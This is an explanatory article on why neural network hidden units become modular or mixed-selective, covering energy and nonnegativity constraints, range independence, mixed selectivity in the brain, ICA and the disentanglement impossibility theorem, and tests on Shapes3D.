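# Modular and mixed-selective units: how the joint distribution of task variables decides between them

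## Task variables, units and costs

A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by weighted connections. It turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the name of the object in the picture, and the units between the two are its hidden units. Most tasks involve more than one variable. Each variable can have its own hidden units, or single units can respond to several variables. Both arrangements occur in artificial networks and in brains. Since 2022, theorists have worked out when each arrangement uses less energy. This depends largely on which combinations of values occur in the data, and much less on how often they occur.

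In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a toy problem that illustrates the choice between modular and mixed-selective units. Each input is a nine-by-nine picture with a single pixel on, divided into nine regions of nine pixels each. The network must output two numbers from one to nine: the region that holds the lit pixel, which stands for *where* an object is, and the pixel's place inside that region, which stands for *what* the object is. The network has 25 hidden units between its 81 inputs and two outputs. In a harder version, the pixels in the region form a rough letter.

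Suppose one hidden unit's activity equals the "where" number, so the unit codes only that number, and another's equals the sum of the two numbers. If the second unit's activity is 7, the input could be place 3 in region 4 or place 5 in region 2, and you need the other units' activity to tell which. A network could solve the task with either kind of unit, as long as the output connections can separate the two numbers.

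### Modular and mixed-selective units

A *source* is a variable that underlies the data or the task. Many papers call it a task variable or a factor. Here the sources are "what" and "where". A *unit* is one neuron, biological or artificial. A unit is *modular* if its activity depends on at most one source, and *mixed-selective* if its activity depends on two or more.

Whether a unit counts as modular or mixed-selective depends on the choice of sources. If the sources were the lit pixel's row and column in the whole picture, a unit that tracked only the region would count as mixed-selective, because the region depends on both. The two required outputs determine the sources in the toy problem, but the experimenter has to choose them in a brain recording.

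A modular code can have several units for the same source. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, call a code disentangled when each unit responds to a single source, even if several units respond to the same one. They allow this because four copies of a unit, each with half its activity and half its outgoing weight, produce the same output as the original. The total energy is also the same, since four times the square of one half is one.

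The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the phrase "mixed selectivity" to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, and reserves it for nonlinear mixing. In linear mixing, a unit's activity is a weighted sum of the sources, as in the unit that adds "what" to "where". In nonlinear mixing, the effect of one source depends on the value of another. For example, a unit might respond to a cup on the left but not to cups in general or to the left side in general. The definition used here covers both kinds.

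The distinction matters for removing a capability from a trained network. If the capability has its own units, deleting them should leave the rest intact, but deleting shared units also damages whatever else those units are used for. Removal may still be possible when units are shared, because Saha, Bergen and Khosla found in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) that two functions using the same units can occupy separate directions in the activity of the whole population.

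### What a unit computes

An artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called the *bias*. With inputs 4 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. With inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1.

Many networks then pass the sum through a simple function, the rectified linear unit or *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

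activity = max(0, weighted sum + bias)

The first example keeps its activity of 2, and the second drops from −1 to 0. A ReLU therefore guarantees nonnegative activity. Biological neurons also have nonnegative activity, because firing rates cannot be negative.

The theory mostly concerns a simpler device, the linear autoencoder. An *autoencoder* is a network that has to reproduce its own input at its output, after passing it through a layer of hidden units. It is linear when every layer computes only weighted sums and biases, with no ReLU. Write *s* for the list of source values in one example and *z* for the list of hidden activities. Dorrell and colleagues then require that

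z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

where W_in and W_out are the tables of input and output weights, and b_in and b_out are the biases. The first equation encodes the sources, the second recovers them exactly, and the third forbids negative activity.

Without a ReLU to cut off negative sums, the weights and biases themselves must keep each unit's activity nonnegative. Each unit's bias has to be large enough to raise its lowest value over the dataset to zero or above. This matters a lot because a large bias incurs a large penalty.

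### The two costs

Many choices of weights satisfy the three conditions. The theory picks out the cheapest, that is, the choice with the smallest value of

mean of |z|² + λ (|W_in|² + |W_out|²)

The first term, the *activity cost*, is the sum of the squared activities of all hidden units, averaged over the examples. The second, the *weight cost*, is the sum of the squares of all the connection weights. The number λ sets how heavily the weight cost counts relative to the activity cost.

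The reasoning behind these penalties comes from neuroscience. The efficient coding hypothesis, which dates from the 1950s, holds that neurons carry the information an animal needs as efficiently as possible. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) interpret the two terms as the energy used by firing and by synapses, and cite evidence that transmission across synapses accounts for the largest share of the energy a spike uses. They square the quantities for mathematical convenience. Some of these ingredients have close counterparts in machine learning. The ReLU keeps activity nonnegative, and *weight decay*, a standard training penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, corresponds to the weight cost. The activity cost has no equally standard counterpart.

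If a source is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and one hidden unit receives it with a positive input weight *w*, the lowest weighted value is −*w*. The bias must therefore be at least *w* to keep the activity nonnegative. With a bias of *w*, the activity is 0, *w* or 2*w*, and its mean square, the activity cost, is 5*w*²/3. When *w* = 1, raising the bias from 1 to 2 increases this cost from 5/3 to 14/3 without adding information about the source.

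If activity were the only cost, the best w would be as close to zero as possible, because an output weight of 1/w could always restore the signal to full size. As Whittington and colleagues point out, the weight cost prevents this. Here it equals λ(w² + 1/w²), and the 1/w² term grows without limit as w approaches zero. With λ = 1, the total cost is smallest when w is about 0.78.

Neither cost favours modular units, either alone or combined with the other. Suppose activity could be negative, all biases are zero, and two units encode two sources, s₁ and s₂. In a modular code, the activities are s₁ and s₂. In a mixed code, they could be (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The squared activities add up to s₁² + s₂² in both codes, for every example. The mixed code is the modular code rotated by 45 degrees, and rotation also leaves the sizes of the weights unchanged. Requiring nonnegative activity makes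 the costs differ, because each unit then needs a bias whose size depends on which source values occur together.

The what-where network relaxes this scheme somewhat. It has a ReLU, and it trades accuracy against cost, whereas the linear model must produce a perfect copy. Dorrell and colleagues trained the what-where network to minimise the squared error of its two outputs plus a penalty, typically 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights and squared hidden activities.

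### Correlation and two kinds of independence

The bias depends on which values occur together, so the theory needs precise terms for how sources combine in a dataset. Two yes/no variables are enough to explain these terms. Suppose there are 100 pictures, each showing a cup or a shoe, on the left or on the right. The variables are "is it a cup?" and "is it on the left?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here are three invented datasets.

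| | Independent | Correlated, all four combinations | One empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, left | 25 | 45 | 10 |
| Cup, right | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Shoe, left | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Shoe, right | 25 | 45 | 50 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

*Correlation* measures how closely two variables rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. In the second dataset, cups are mostly on the left and shoes mostly on the right, so the correlation is strong, at 0.80.

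Two variables are *statistically independent* if knowing the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other's values. In the first dataset, the object is on the left in half of all pictures and in half of the pictures of cups. In the second, learning that the object is a cup raises the probability that it is on the left from 50% to 90%, so the variables are dependent.

*Mutual information* measures that dependence. Latham and Roudi's *Mutual information* (2009) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, with uncertainty counted in yes/no questions, or bits. In the second dataset, left and right are equally common, so the uncertainty about the side is one bit. Once the object is known, one side has a 90% probability, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits.

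It is zero only when the variables are statistically independent, which makes it a more thorough test than correlation. A variable that is equally often −1, 0 and 1 has zero correlation with its own square, although anyone who knows the variable knows the square exactly. Mutual information registers that link. (For two yes/no variables the problem does not arise: if their correlation is zero, they are independent.)

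Two sources are *range independent* if their extreme values occur in every combination, however rarely. A *corner* is a combination in which two or more sources take extreme values. Both values of a yes/no variable are extremes, so each of the four rows of pictures in the table is a corner. The second dataset contains all four corners, so its variables are range independent despite their strong correlation. They would still be range independent if the dataset had one picture of a cup on the right instead of five. The third dataset has no pictures of a cup on the right, so its variables are not range independent.

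By correlation or by mutual information, the second dataset is much the more tangled of the two. By range independence the order reverses.

When each source has more than two values, most combinations are not corners. The what-where task has 81 combinations, and only four of them pair two extreme values (1 with 1, 1 with 9, 9 with 1 and 9 with 9). Range independence still holds if every picture in the middle of that grid is removed, but it fails if the pictures at a single corner are removed.

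Statistical independence implies range independence in principle. If independent sources each have a nonzero probability of taking an extreme value, the probability of the combination is the product of those probabilities, which is also nonzero. A finite dataset can still miss the combination. If two independent sources each reach their maximum once in a thousand examples, both do so together about once in a million, so a dataset of ten thousand examples will probably not include an example of both maxima together. The theory uses only the examples in the dataset, so a combination that is possible but absent does not count toward range independence.

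The first theorem in this line of work, from 2022, assumed that the sources were statistically independent. The 2024 theorem showed that the lowest-cost linear autoencoder is modular whenever no corner of the sources' joint distribution is empty, however the sources are correlated. If a corner is empty, the lowest-cost autoencoder may be modular or mixed, depending on how much of the corner is missing and how the sources correlate.

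## Explanations of mixed and separate coding before 2022

### Economy of impulses

The idea that neurons keep their activity low long predates the theorems about it. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode incoming messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here means the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. If the number of fibres and the timing are fixed, a relay can reduce that share only by sending fewer impulses. Under this hypothesis, a relay therefore gives the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses and keeps outputs with more impulses for rare inputs.

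Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. In each time step a fibre either carries one impulse or carries none. Suppose both inputs are infrequent, and B hardly ever fires without A. With some invented frequencies, the rule gives this code:

| Input | Times per 100 steps | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
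| A and B | 11 | 22 | Y | 11 |
| A alone | 8 | 8 | X | 8 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | | 21 |

The code uses about a third fewer impulses and loses no information, because every input still has its own output. Y fires whenever B does. X fires when A and B differ, so neither input alone explains its response. X is therefore mixed-selective, and it became so because A and B are correlated. Using fewer impulses does not by itself favour one unit per variable.

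Barlow argued for units with a single meaning on the grounds that the cortex has many neurons, and a larger population can carry the same information with fewer impulses. For example, four fibres can give each of 16 equally likely messages its own pattern, using an average of two impulses per message. With 16 fibres, each message can have its own fibre and needs only one impulse. Barlow speculated that at the highest level of the brain only a few units, or even one, might be active at any instant, much as a writer evokes a complex scene with a few words from a large vocabulary. In 1972 he developed this idea into a "neuron doctrine" of perception, in which each active high-level cell stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word can name.

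A fibre with a single meaning can still depend on several variables, though. If the 16 messages are the combinations of four yes/no variables, a fibre reserved for one message depends on all four.

In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow gave up much of the economic argument, writing that the original hypothesis had over-emphasised compression and economy in neuron numbers. The two human optic nerves together contain about two million axons, while the primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons, so redundancy probably increases along the pathway. Compressed codes also make learning harder. To learn what an input predicts, an animal has to estimate how often that input occurs, and neurons that also fire for other inputs make the estimate less accurate. In a simple model, counting 1,000 different inputs reliably takes roughly 1,000 units, although ten would be enough to tell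 the inputs apart.

### Mixing and the linear readout

The argument for mixed coding concerns what a downstream neuron can do with the code. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. It should eat the fruit only if it matches the smell. Let C be the smell and S the fruit, each 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry. A *linear readout* is a downstream neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold.

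Suppose the readout receives one pure unit for C, with weight *a*, and one for S, with weight *b*. The two matches give sums of 0 and *a* + *b*, and the two mismatches give *a* and *b*. If both matches were above the threshold and neither mismatch was, the matches would have a larger total than the mismatches. But both pairs total *a* + *b*, so no choice of weights works. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Adding a linear mixed unit does not help, because the readout would still receive a weighted sum of C and S plus a constant.

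Now add a nonlinear mixed unit with activity 1 − S × C, which is silent only when both smell and fruit are strawberry. Give the three units the weights −1, −1 and −2:

| Smell C | Fruit S | Mixed unit 1 − SC | Weighted sum | Should the mouse eat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | No |

A threshold of −2.5 now solves the task. Pure and linear mixed units place the four conditions at the corners of a flat figure, where no straight cut separates one diagonal pair from the other. The nonlinear unit moves one corner out of the plane, forming a tetrahedron whose corners a flat cut can separate into any two groups. With four conditions, only the matching rule and its opposite need the extra dimension, but such rules become the majority as the number of conditions grows.

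The best-known evidence for this account was published in 2013 and came from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Three of the people who wrote the review had also worked on that study. On each trial a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay it either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in order by looking at them. There were 24 conditions, from four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test.

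The researchers estimated how many ways a linear readout could learn to sort the 24 conditions into "yes" and "no". A code with *d* dimensions allows about 2^d^ such sortings. They enlarged the recorded population by relabelling the objects in the real recordings to make extra neurons, and found that its dimensionality reached the maximum of 24. The dimensionality of a simulated population of pure units with matching noise stayed below eight.

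When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, the dimensionality fell, even though a decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. This difference in dimensionality disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they subtracted the linear part. Nonlinear mixing was therefore correlated with correct behaviour, but nobody manipulated the mixing to test whether it was a cause. The second object was also never the same as the first, so four of the 16 object pairs never occurred. In the later theory, missing combinations can favour mixed units purely because they are more efficient.

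Other recordings show less of the effect. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas, with more in the prefrontal area.

Flexibility also reduces generalisation. If each of the four combinations of smell and fruit had its own unit, a readout could learn any rule. But if it was trained to recognise strawberries only on trials with a banana smell, it would have learned nothing about strawberries after a strawberry smell, because a different unit is active then. With a pure unit for the fruit, what it learned would apply after either smell without further training.

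Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for both properties in monkeys. They counted a variable as abstract if a decoder trained on some task conditions could also read it in conditions left out of training. In both brain areas, and in simulated networks, several variables passed this test while a linear readout could still decode many others, so one property does not fully exclude the other.

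In the mouse example, if the mixed unit were a tenth as active, the readout could still solve the matching task with a weight of −20 instead of −2, and the pure units would still carry the fruit's identity from one smell to the other. But the larger weight would amplify any noise in the mixed unit.

No brain has enough neurons to mix all variables. *V* yes/no variables have 2^V^ combinations, so 20 variables would require about a million neurons for maximal dimensionality. If the variables are split evenly between two separate tasks, about 2,000 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues suggest that oscillations and neuromodulators select which variables a circuit mixes at a given moment. They suggest that pure selectivity occurs mainly where sensory signals enter the brain and motor signals leave it.

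None of this explains why a neuron would code one variable rather than a weighted sum of two. Tye and colleagues note that the two codes are equivalent for a linear readout. Any preference between them therefore has to come from the resources each code requires.

### Undoing a mixture of independent sources

Researchers in signal processing and machine learning wanted to recover sources from data that mix them. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each observed signal is a weighted sum of statistically independent sources, as when two microphones each pick up two people talking. It can recover the sources without knowing the weights if at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

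ICA usually begins with whitening, which transforms the signals until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. What remains unknown is a rotation, and correlation cannot reveal it, because rotating such signals leaves them uncorrelated. Take two independent sources that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. A 45-degree rotation gives

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The variables u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because v is zero whenever u is nonzero. Here only the original sources, up to their order and signs, are independent, so an algorithm can find the right rotation by testing for independence. This test doesn't work for two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance, because they form a round cloud that looks the same after every rotation.

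In the early 2000s Mark Plumbley showed that nonnegativity can replace the independence test. His nonnegative ICA assumes independent, nonnegative sources that take values arbitrarily close to zero. The algorithm whitens the data without subtracting the mean, then looks for a rotation that makes every output nonnegative. The only such rotations recover the sources, perhaps in a different order.

The outputs of a rotation have perpendicular lists of weights, and two perpendicular lists without negative entries cannot both give weight to the same source. Any rotation that mixes sources must therefore use a negative weight somewhere, as v does for s₂. An example with s₂ = 1 and s₁ close to zero then makes v about −0.71. This step requires only that such examples occur, however rarely. Range independence has a similar requirement.

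### The impossibility theorem

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to disentangle images in the same way, without labels, although the route from sources such as position and colour to pixels is far from linear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the sources are independent. Their proof constructs a second set of variables that has the same distribution as the sources but mixes all of them:

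1. Replace each source's value by its rank, the fraction of values that lie below it. Each source is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to the matching point on a standard bell curve. The sources are now independent Gaussians, and none has yet mixed with another.
3. Rotate or reflect the round cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries. The distribution stays the same, but every coordinate now depends on every source.
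4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution but leaves the mixing in place.

For example, if two sources are uniform between 0 and 1 and step 3 uses the sum and difference from the ICA example, source values of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.82 and 0.82. Changing only the second source, from 0.5 to 0.9, changes both new variables, to 0.97 and 0.50.

For any process that generates images from the sources, a second process can start from the new variables, undo the four steps and generate the same images. The two processes produce identical data, so no method that uses only the images can determine which variables are the real ones. A code that is perfectly disentangled for one set of variables is entangled for the other. Step 3 allows infinitely many matrices, so there are infinitely many alternative sets.

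This does not contradict ICA, because ICA allows only linear mixing and the four steps together warp the data nonlinearly. Rotating data spread uniformly over a square tilts the square, and an algorithm can detect the tilt. The warp moves the points around inside the square but keeps their distribution uniform.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all data, but a particular method might still work on real images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its hidden code and penalises departures from a simple assumed distribution. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each setting.

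On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings chosen by their score on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset only 59.3% of the time, on the same measure of disentanglement.

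They also found no evidence that higher disentanglement scores reliably reduced the number of examples needed to learn a later task. As they acknowledge, this result is weak because the models had not reliably disentangled the factors. Five of the six measures of disentanglement broadly agreed with one another. The exception was Modularity, which tests whether each hidden dimension depends on at most one factor.

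To get around the theorem, a method has to restrict the model so that it prefers some solutions to others, and the data so that the preferred solution is the true one. Linear ICA does this by assuming linear mixing and non-Gaussian sources. In 2021 Horan, Richardson and Weiss proved that sources can also be recovered from nonlinear mixtures if the sources are non-Gaussian and the map from sources to data preserves small distances. The distance condition excludes the warp in Locatello's proof, which stretches some regions and squeezes others. Other researchers have used the order of frames in a video, or labels that indicate only which examples share a factor. Whittington and colleagues instead restricted the model by requiring nonnegative activity and penalizing energy use, and assumed that the sources are independent and that the hidden units encode them linearly.

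## The 2022 theorem for independent variables

Whittington and colleagues released their proof in October 2022 and presented it in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It consists of two theorems. In Theorem 1, the units have direct access to the sources, which isolates the penalty due to the bias. In Theorem 2, they receive only a mixture of the sources, as in independent component analysis, and the network must reproduce that mixture.

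### Theorem 1: a mixed unit needs a larger bias

Suppose there are *k* independent sources, each with mean 0, variance σ², lowest value −*a* and highest value *a*. The activities are linear in the sources:

z = Ms + b

M_jk is how strongly unit *j* responds to source *k*, and b_j is the bias of unit *j*. Activities must be nonnegative, and the variances of the units must add up to a fixed positive number C. Without the variance condition, zero activity in every unit would minimize the activity penalty. By Theorem 1, every code that minimizes the penalty under these constraints is modular.

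The proof works out what a single unit costs. Take a unit that responds to two sources with strengths m₁ and m₂. The mean square of any variable is its variance plus the square of its mean. The sources average zero, so the mean of the unit is simply its bias *b*:

mean of z² = σ²(m₁² + m₂²) + b²

The bias has to cancel the lowest value that the weighted sum can take. Because the sources are independent, both can be at their least favourable extreme at once, and the lowest value is −a(|m₁| + |m₂|). The cheapest permitted bias is therefore a(|m₁| + |m₂|), which is the sum of the biases that two separate units would need. Squaring it gives

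b² = a²(m₁² + m₂²) + 2a²|m₁||m₂|

In the total cost of all the units, the terms without a product add up to (σ² + a²) times the sum of all the squared strengths. That sum equals C/σ² in every permitted code, so the total cost differs between codes only through the cross terms, 2a²|m₁||m₂|. These are never negative, and they are all zero only if no unit responds to more than one source. The same expansion works for units that respond to three or more sources, with one cross term for each pair.

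For example, let both sources be uniform between −1 and 1, so that σ² = 1/3 and *a* = 1, and take a unit that computes 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂. Its variance is (0.64 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.33. The minimum of the weighted sum is −1.4, at s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1, so the bias must be 1.4. The activity cost is 0.33 + 1.96, or about 2.29. Two separate units that compute 0.8s₁ and 0.6s₂ have the same total variance but need biases of only 0.8 and 0.6. Their total activity cost is 0.33 + 0.64 + 0.36, or about 1.33. The difference of 0.96 is the cross term, 2 × 0.8 × 0.6.

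This argument uses independence twice, but a weaker condition is enough each time. The variances add as long as the sources are uncorrelated, and the lowest values add as long as the extreme combinations occur in the data, however rarely.

Theorem 1 rules out mixed units, but it allows a network to ignore some of the sources. For example, a single unit that computes s₁ + 1 also has a variance of 0.33 and a cost of 1.33, but it carries no information about s₂.

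### Theorem 2: reproducing a mixture

In Theorem 2 the network has to account for every source. It receives data x = Ds, in which the matrix D mixes the sources, and it must reproduce the data exactly from its activities through readout weights W and an offset. There must be at least as many units as sources. The theorem also assumes the following:

- The activities are nonnegative and linear in the sources. Whittington and colleagues added the linearity assumption to this theorem in October 2026, after a reader found an error in the published proof.
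- The squared readout weights add up to a fixed number K.
- The columns of D are perpendicular and equally long, which means that each source moves the data equally far and in a direction of its own.

Then every code with the lowest activity cost is modular, and every source has at least one unit.

Like the fixed variance in Theorem 1, the fixed readout norm K prevents the network from shrinking its activity indefinitely and compensating with larger weights.

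Fixing K also prevents the network's response to a source from shrinking to zero. Suppose the two sources are uniform as before, the columns of D have length 1, and K = 2. If separate units respond to the sources with strengths m₁ and m₂, the readout weights are 1/m₁ and 1/m₂. When both strengths are 1, the squared weights add up to 2 and the activity cost is 2.67. If m₁² rises to 2, m₂² can fall only to 0.67, and the activity cost rises to 3.56. As m₂ approaches zero, the weight 1/m₂ grows without limit and breaks the constraint.

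What remains is the choice between this code and its rotations, which all have the same readout norm:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Squared readout weights | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ + 1 | s₂ + 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ + 1.4 | 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 1.4 | 2 | 4.59 |
| (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + √2 | (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + √2 | 2 | 4.67 |

The general proof has the same structure. It first shows that, for a given K, the sum of the squared strengths has a lower bound, which a code reaches only if its responses to the different sources are perpendicular and equally strong. Modular codes can meet that condition, and they are the only codes without cross terms.

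The assumption about D limits which mixtures the theorem covers. It holds approximately when many measurements are random mixtures of a few sources. For other mixtures, Whittington and colleagues give an informal argument and conjecture that separate units are still optimal if the weight penalty is small.

A simple case contradicts that conjecture. Suppose the data consist of (s₁ + s₂)/√2 at full strength and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 at 5% strength, and the network minimises a loss, the sum of an activity penalty and its squared readout weights. The best code with separate units for s₁ and s₂ has a loss of 3.27. A code with one unit for the sum and another for the difference has a loss of 3.21, because the unit for the difference can be almost silent. Reducing the weight penalty multiplies both losses by the same factor, so the mixed code still has the lower loss. Even when the sources are independent,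 the best code can therefore depend on what the network has to output.

### The answer to the impossibility theorem

The impossibility proof by Locatello and colleagues depends on a rotation that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) describe the two biological constraints as ways of breaking such symmetries. The energy constraint fixes the scale of the activity, and the nonnegativity constraint breaks its rotational symmetry.

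When two units each encode one of two independent uniform sources, a plot of one unit's activity against the other's fills a square. Rotating the code tilts the square. The activity penalty is the mean squared distance from the origin, which a rotation about the origin doesn't change. But activity must be nonnegative, so the square has to stay in the upper right quadrant. An upright square can sit with two sides along the axes, while a tilted one can touch them only at its corners, so its centre is further from the origin and its penalty is higher.

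A large enough bias moves a square at any tilt into the nonnegative quadrant, so nonnegativity alone doesn't determine the tilt. Energy is lowest for the upright square, whose sides run along the source axes.

Gaussian sources are an exception, as they are in linear independent component analysis. A Gaussian source has no lowest value, so no finite bias is large enough to keep every response nonnegative. A finite sample does have a lowest value, but samples from two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud, which needs about the same bias at any rotation.

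The 2022 theorem also leaves nonlinear mixtures open, and these were the main target of the impossibility theorem. Locatello's construction warps the sources into new variables with exactly the same joint distribution. A deep network could give each original source its own unit, or do the same for each warped variable. Both codes would be nonnegative, and their activities would have the same distribution and therefore the same activity cost. Any preference for the original sources would have to come from the weights needed to compute and decode the code. No theorem in the 2022 work shows that those weights favour the original sources, and the evidence for nonlinear data is experimental.

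Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use a different assumption to prove that the sources of some nonlinear mixtures are determined up to their order and a rescaling of each one. They assume that, at every point, small changes in any two sources move the data in perpendicular directions, which is a local version of the perpendicular columns in Theorem 2. The proof also requires some smoothness conditions. The sources may be statistically dependent, as long as all combinations of their values are possible.

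Simon and colleagues illustrate that last condition with the position of a ball on a field. The position can be described by the ball's distances along two sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the right-angle condition. On a rectangular field, though, the ball can be at the largest distance from the centre only in the directions of the four corners, so the second description fails the condition on combinations. Range independence is a weaker requirement because it concerns only combinations of extreme values. The proof uses neither nonnegativity nor an energy cost, so it does not explain why a network with those constraints would separate a nonlinear mixture.

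### Tests in linear and deep networks

The theorems identify the optimal code, but training might not find it. Whittington and colleagues therefore trained a series of networks, starting with a case close to the theory. They generated 200,000 examples from six independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1. The input was a random rotation of the six sources, and the target was six random weighted sums of them. The network had one linear hidden layer of 188 units. Training minimised the prediction error plus penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights.

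With all three penalties in place, the hidden layer split into groups of units, one for each source. Without them, most units carried information about several sources. Removing any one penalty also made the units mixed, which fits the theory. If activity can be negative, units need no bias. If activity is not penalised, neither is a large bias. If weights are not penalised, the network can shrink its activity, including the bias, towards zero.

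The result goes somewhat beyond Theorem 2, because six random weighted sums of six sources do not generally satisfy the condition on D.

The researchers next tested deep networks with five hidden layers of ReLU units on the same data, and all five layers separated the sources. They then cubed every input value and left the targets unchanged, so the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion. In this case, the early layers had mixed units, and only the later layers separated the sources.

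The last hidden layer feeds the output through a weighted sum, so it resembles the case the theorem covers. The early layers must compute nonlinear functions of the inputs, and their activity cannot yet be linear in the sources. Whittington and colleagues conjecture that the constraints make every layer as linear in the sources and as modular as its computation allows. If they are right, a search for modular units in a deep network could fail in one layer and succeed in another.

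Autoencoders gave similar results without any targets. The data had 50 dimensions, each a random weighted sum of the six sources, and the network had to reproduce them through ten hidden units. In a harder version, a small random ReLU network generated the data from the sources, and the autoencoder had three more layers on each side of the ten units. In both versions, the sources separated only when all the constraints were present. The nonlinear version is evidence that the effect extends beyond the proof, although data from one small random network are a mild test of nonlinear mixing.

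### Why sparsity is not enough

A ReLU silences many units, so Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparse activity, with few units active at a time, is what separates the sources. They penalised the sum of the absolute activities, a standard way to encourage sparsity. On the data with six uniform sources, this penalty alone did not produce modular units at any strength they tried. A sparsity penalty on the weights did not produce them either.

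For uniform sources, the penalty favours mixing. Suppose two sources lie between −1 and 1 and activity can be negative, so no bias is needed. Two units that each encode one source have a mean absolute activity of 0.5 each, or 1.00 in total. If the units instead compute (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, the total falls to 0.94, because when one unit is far from zero, the other is close to zero.

Requiring activity to be nonnegative reverses the order. The mean absolute activity of a linear unit then equals its bias, and the totals are 2.00 for the separate units and 2.83 for the mixed ones. Nonnegativity therefore matters more here than the exact form of the activity penalty.

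Categories differ from independent variables because each example belongs to exactly one category. Whittington and colleagues prove a related theorem that, for equally common categories and under conditions like those of Theorem 2, the nonnegative code that uses the least energy never uses one unit for two categories. In a simulation with six categories, a sparsity penalty on its own also separated them. No two categories occur together, so the joint distribution of every pair has an empty corner, and separate units still use the least energy.

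### Images with known factors

The most demanding test used Shapes3D, a set of 480,000 computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. Six factors vary: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, the object's shape and size, and the orientation of the camera. Every combination of their values occurs exactly once, so the factors are independent, as the theorem assumes. The test therefore cannot show what happens when factors are correlated.

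Whittington and colleagues added their constraints to a variational autoencoder with ten hidden units. They used a ReLU to keep each unit's mean activity nonnegative and a penalty to keep some of the decoder's weights small. They added no separate activity penalty because the model's standard objective already penalises large activity. For comparison, they trained the β-VAE, a popular variant that multiplies this penalty by a number β to encourage separation.

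Stronger weight penalties gave better separation, and the constrained networks generally scored higher than the β-VAE at any tested value of β. Adding only a ReLU to the β-VAE also raised its scores, as the argument from nonnegativity predicts. The constrained networks combined good separation with accurate reconstruction. On a second dataset, dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, the β-VAEs with the best separation reconstructed the images poorly because they had stopped using some of their hidden units.

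A later comparison was less favourable. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, applied the constraints to an ordinary autoencoder, without the noise of the variational kind. Whittington also took part in this work. The researchers tuned one penalty for each method and then trained five new networks with the best setting. Their modularity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each hidden unit carries information about only one factor. These are the scores on Shapes3D:

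| Method | Modularity score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with nonnegativity and energy costs | 0.56 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder with quantized hidden units | 0.95 |

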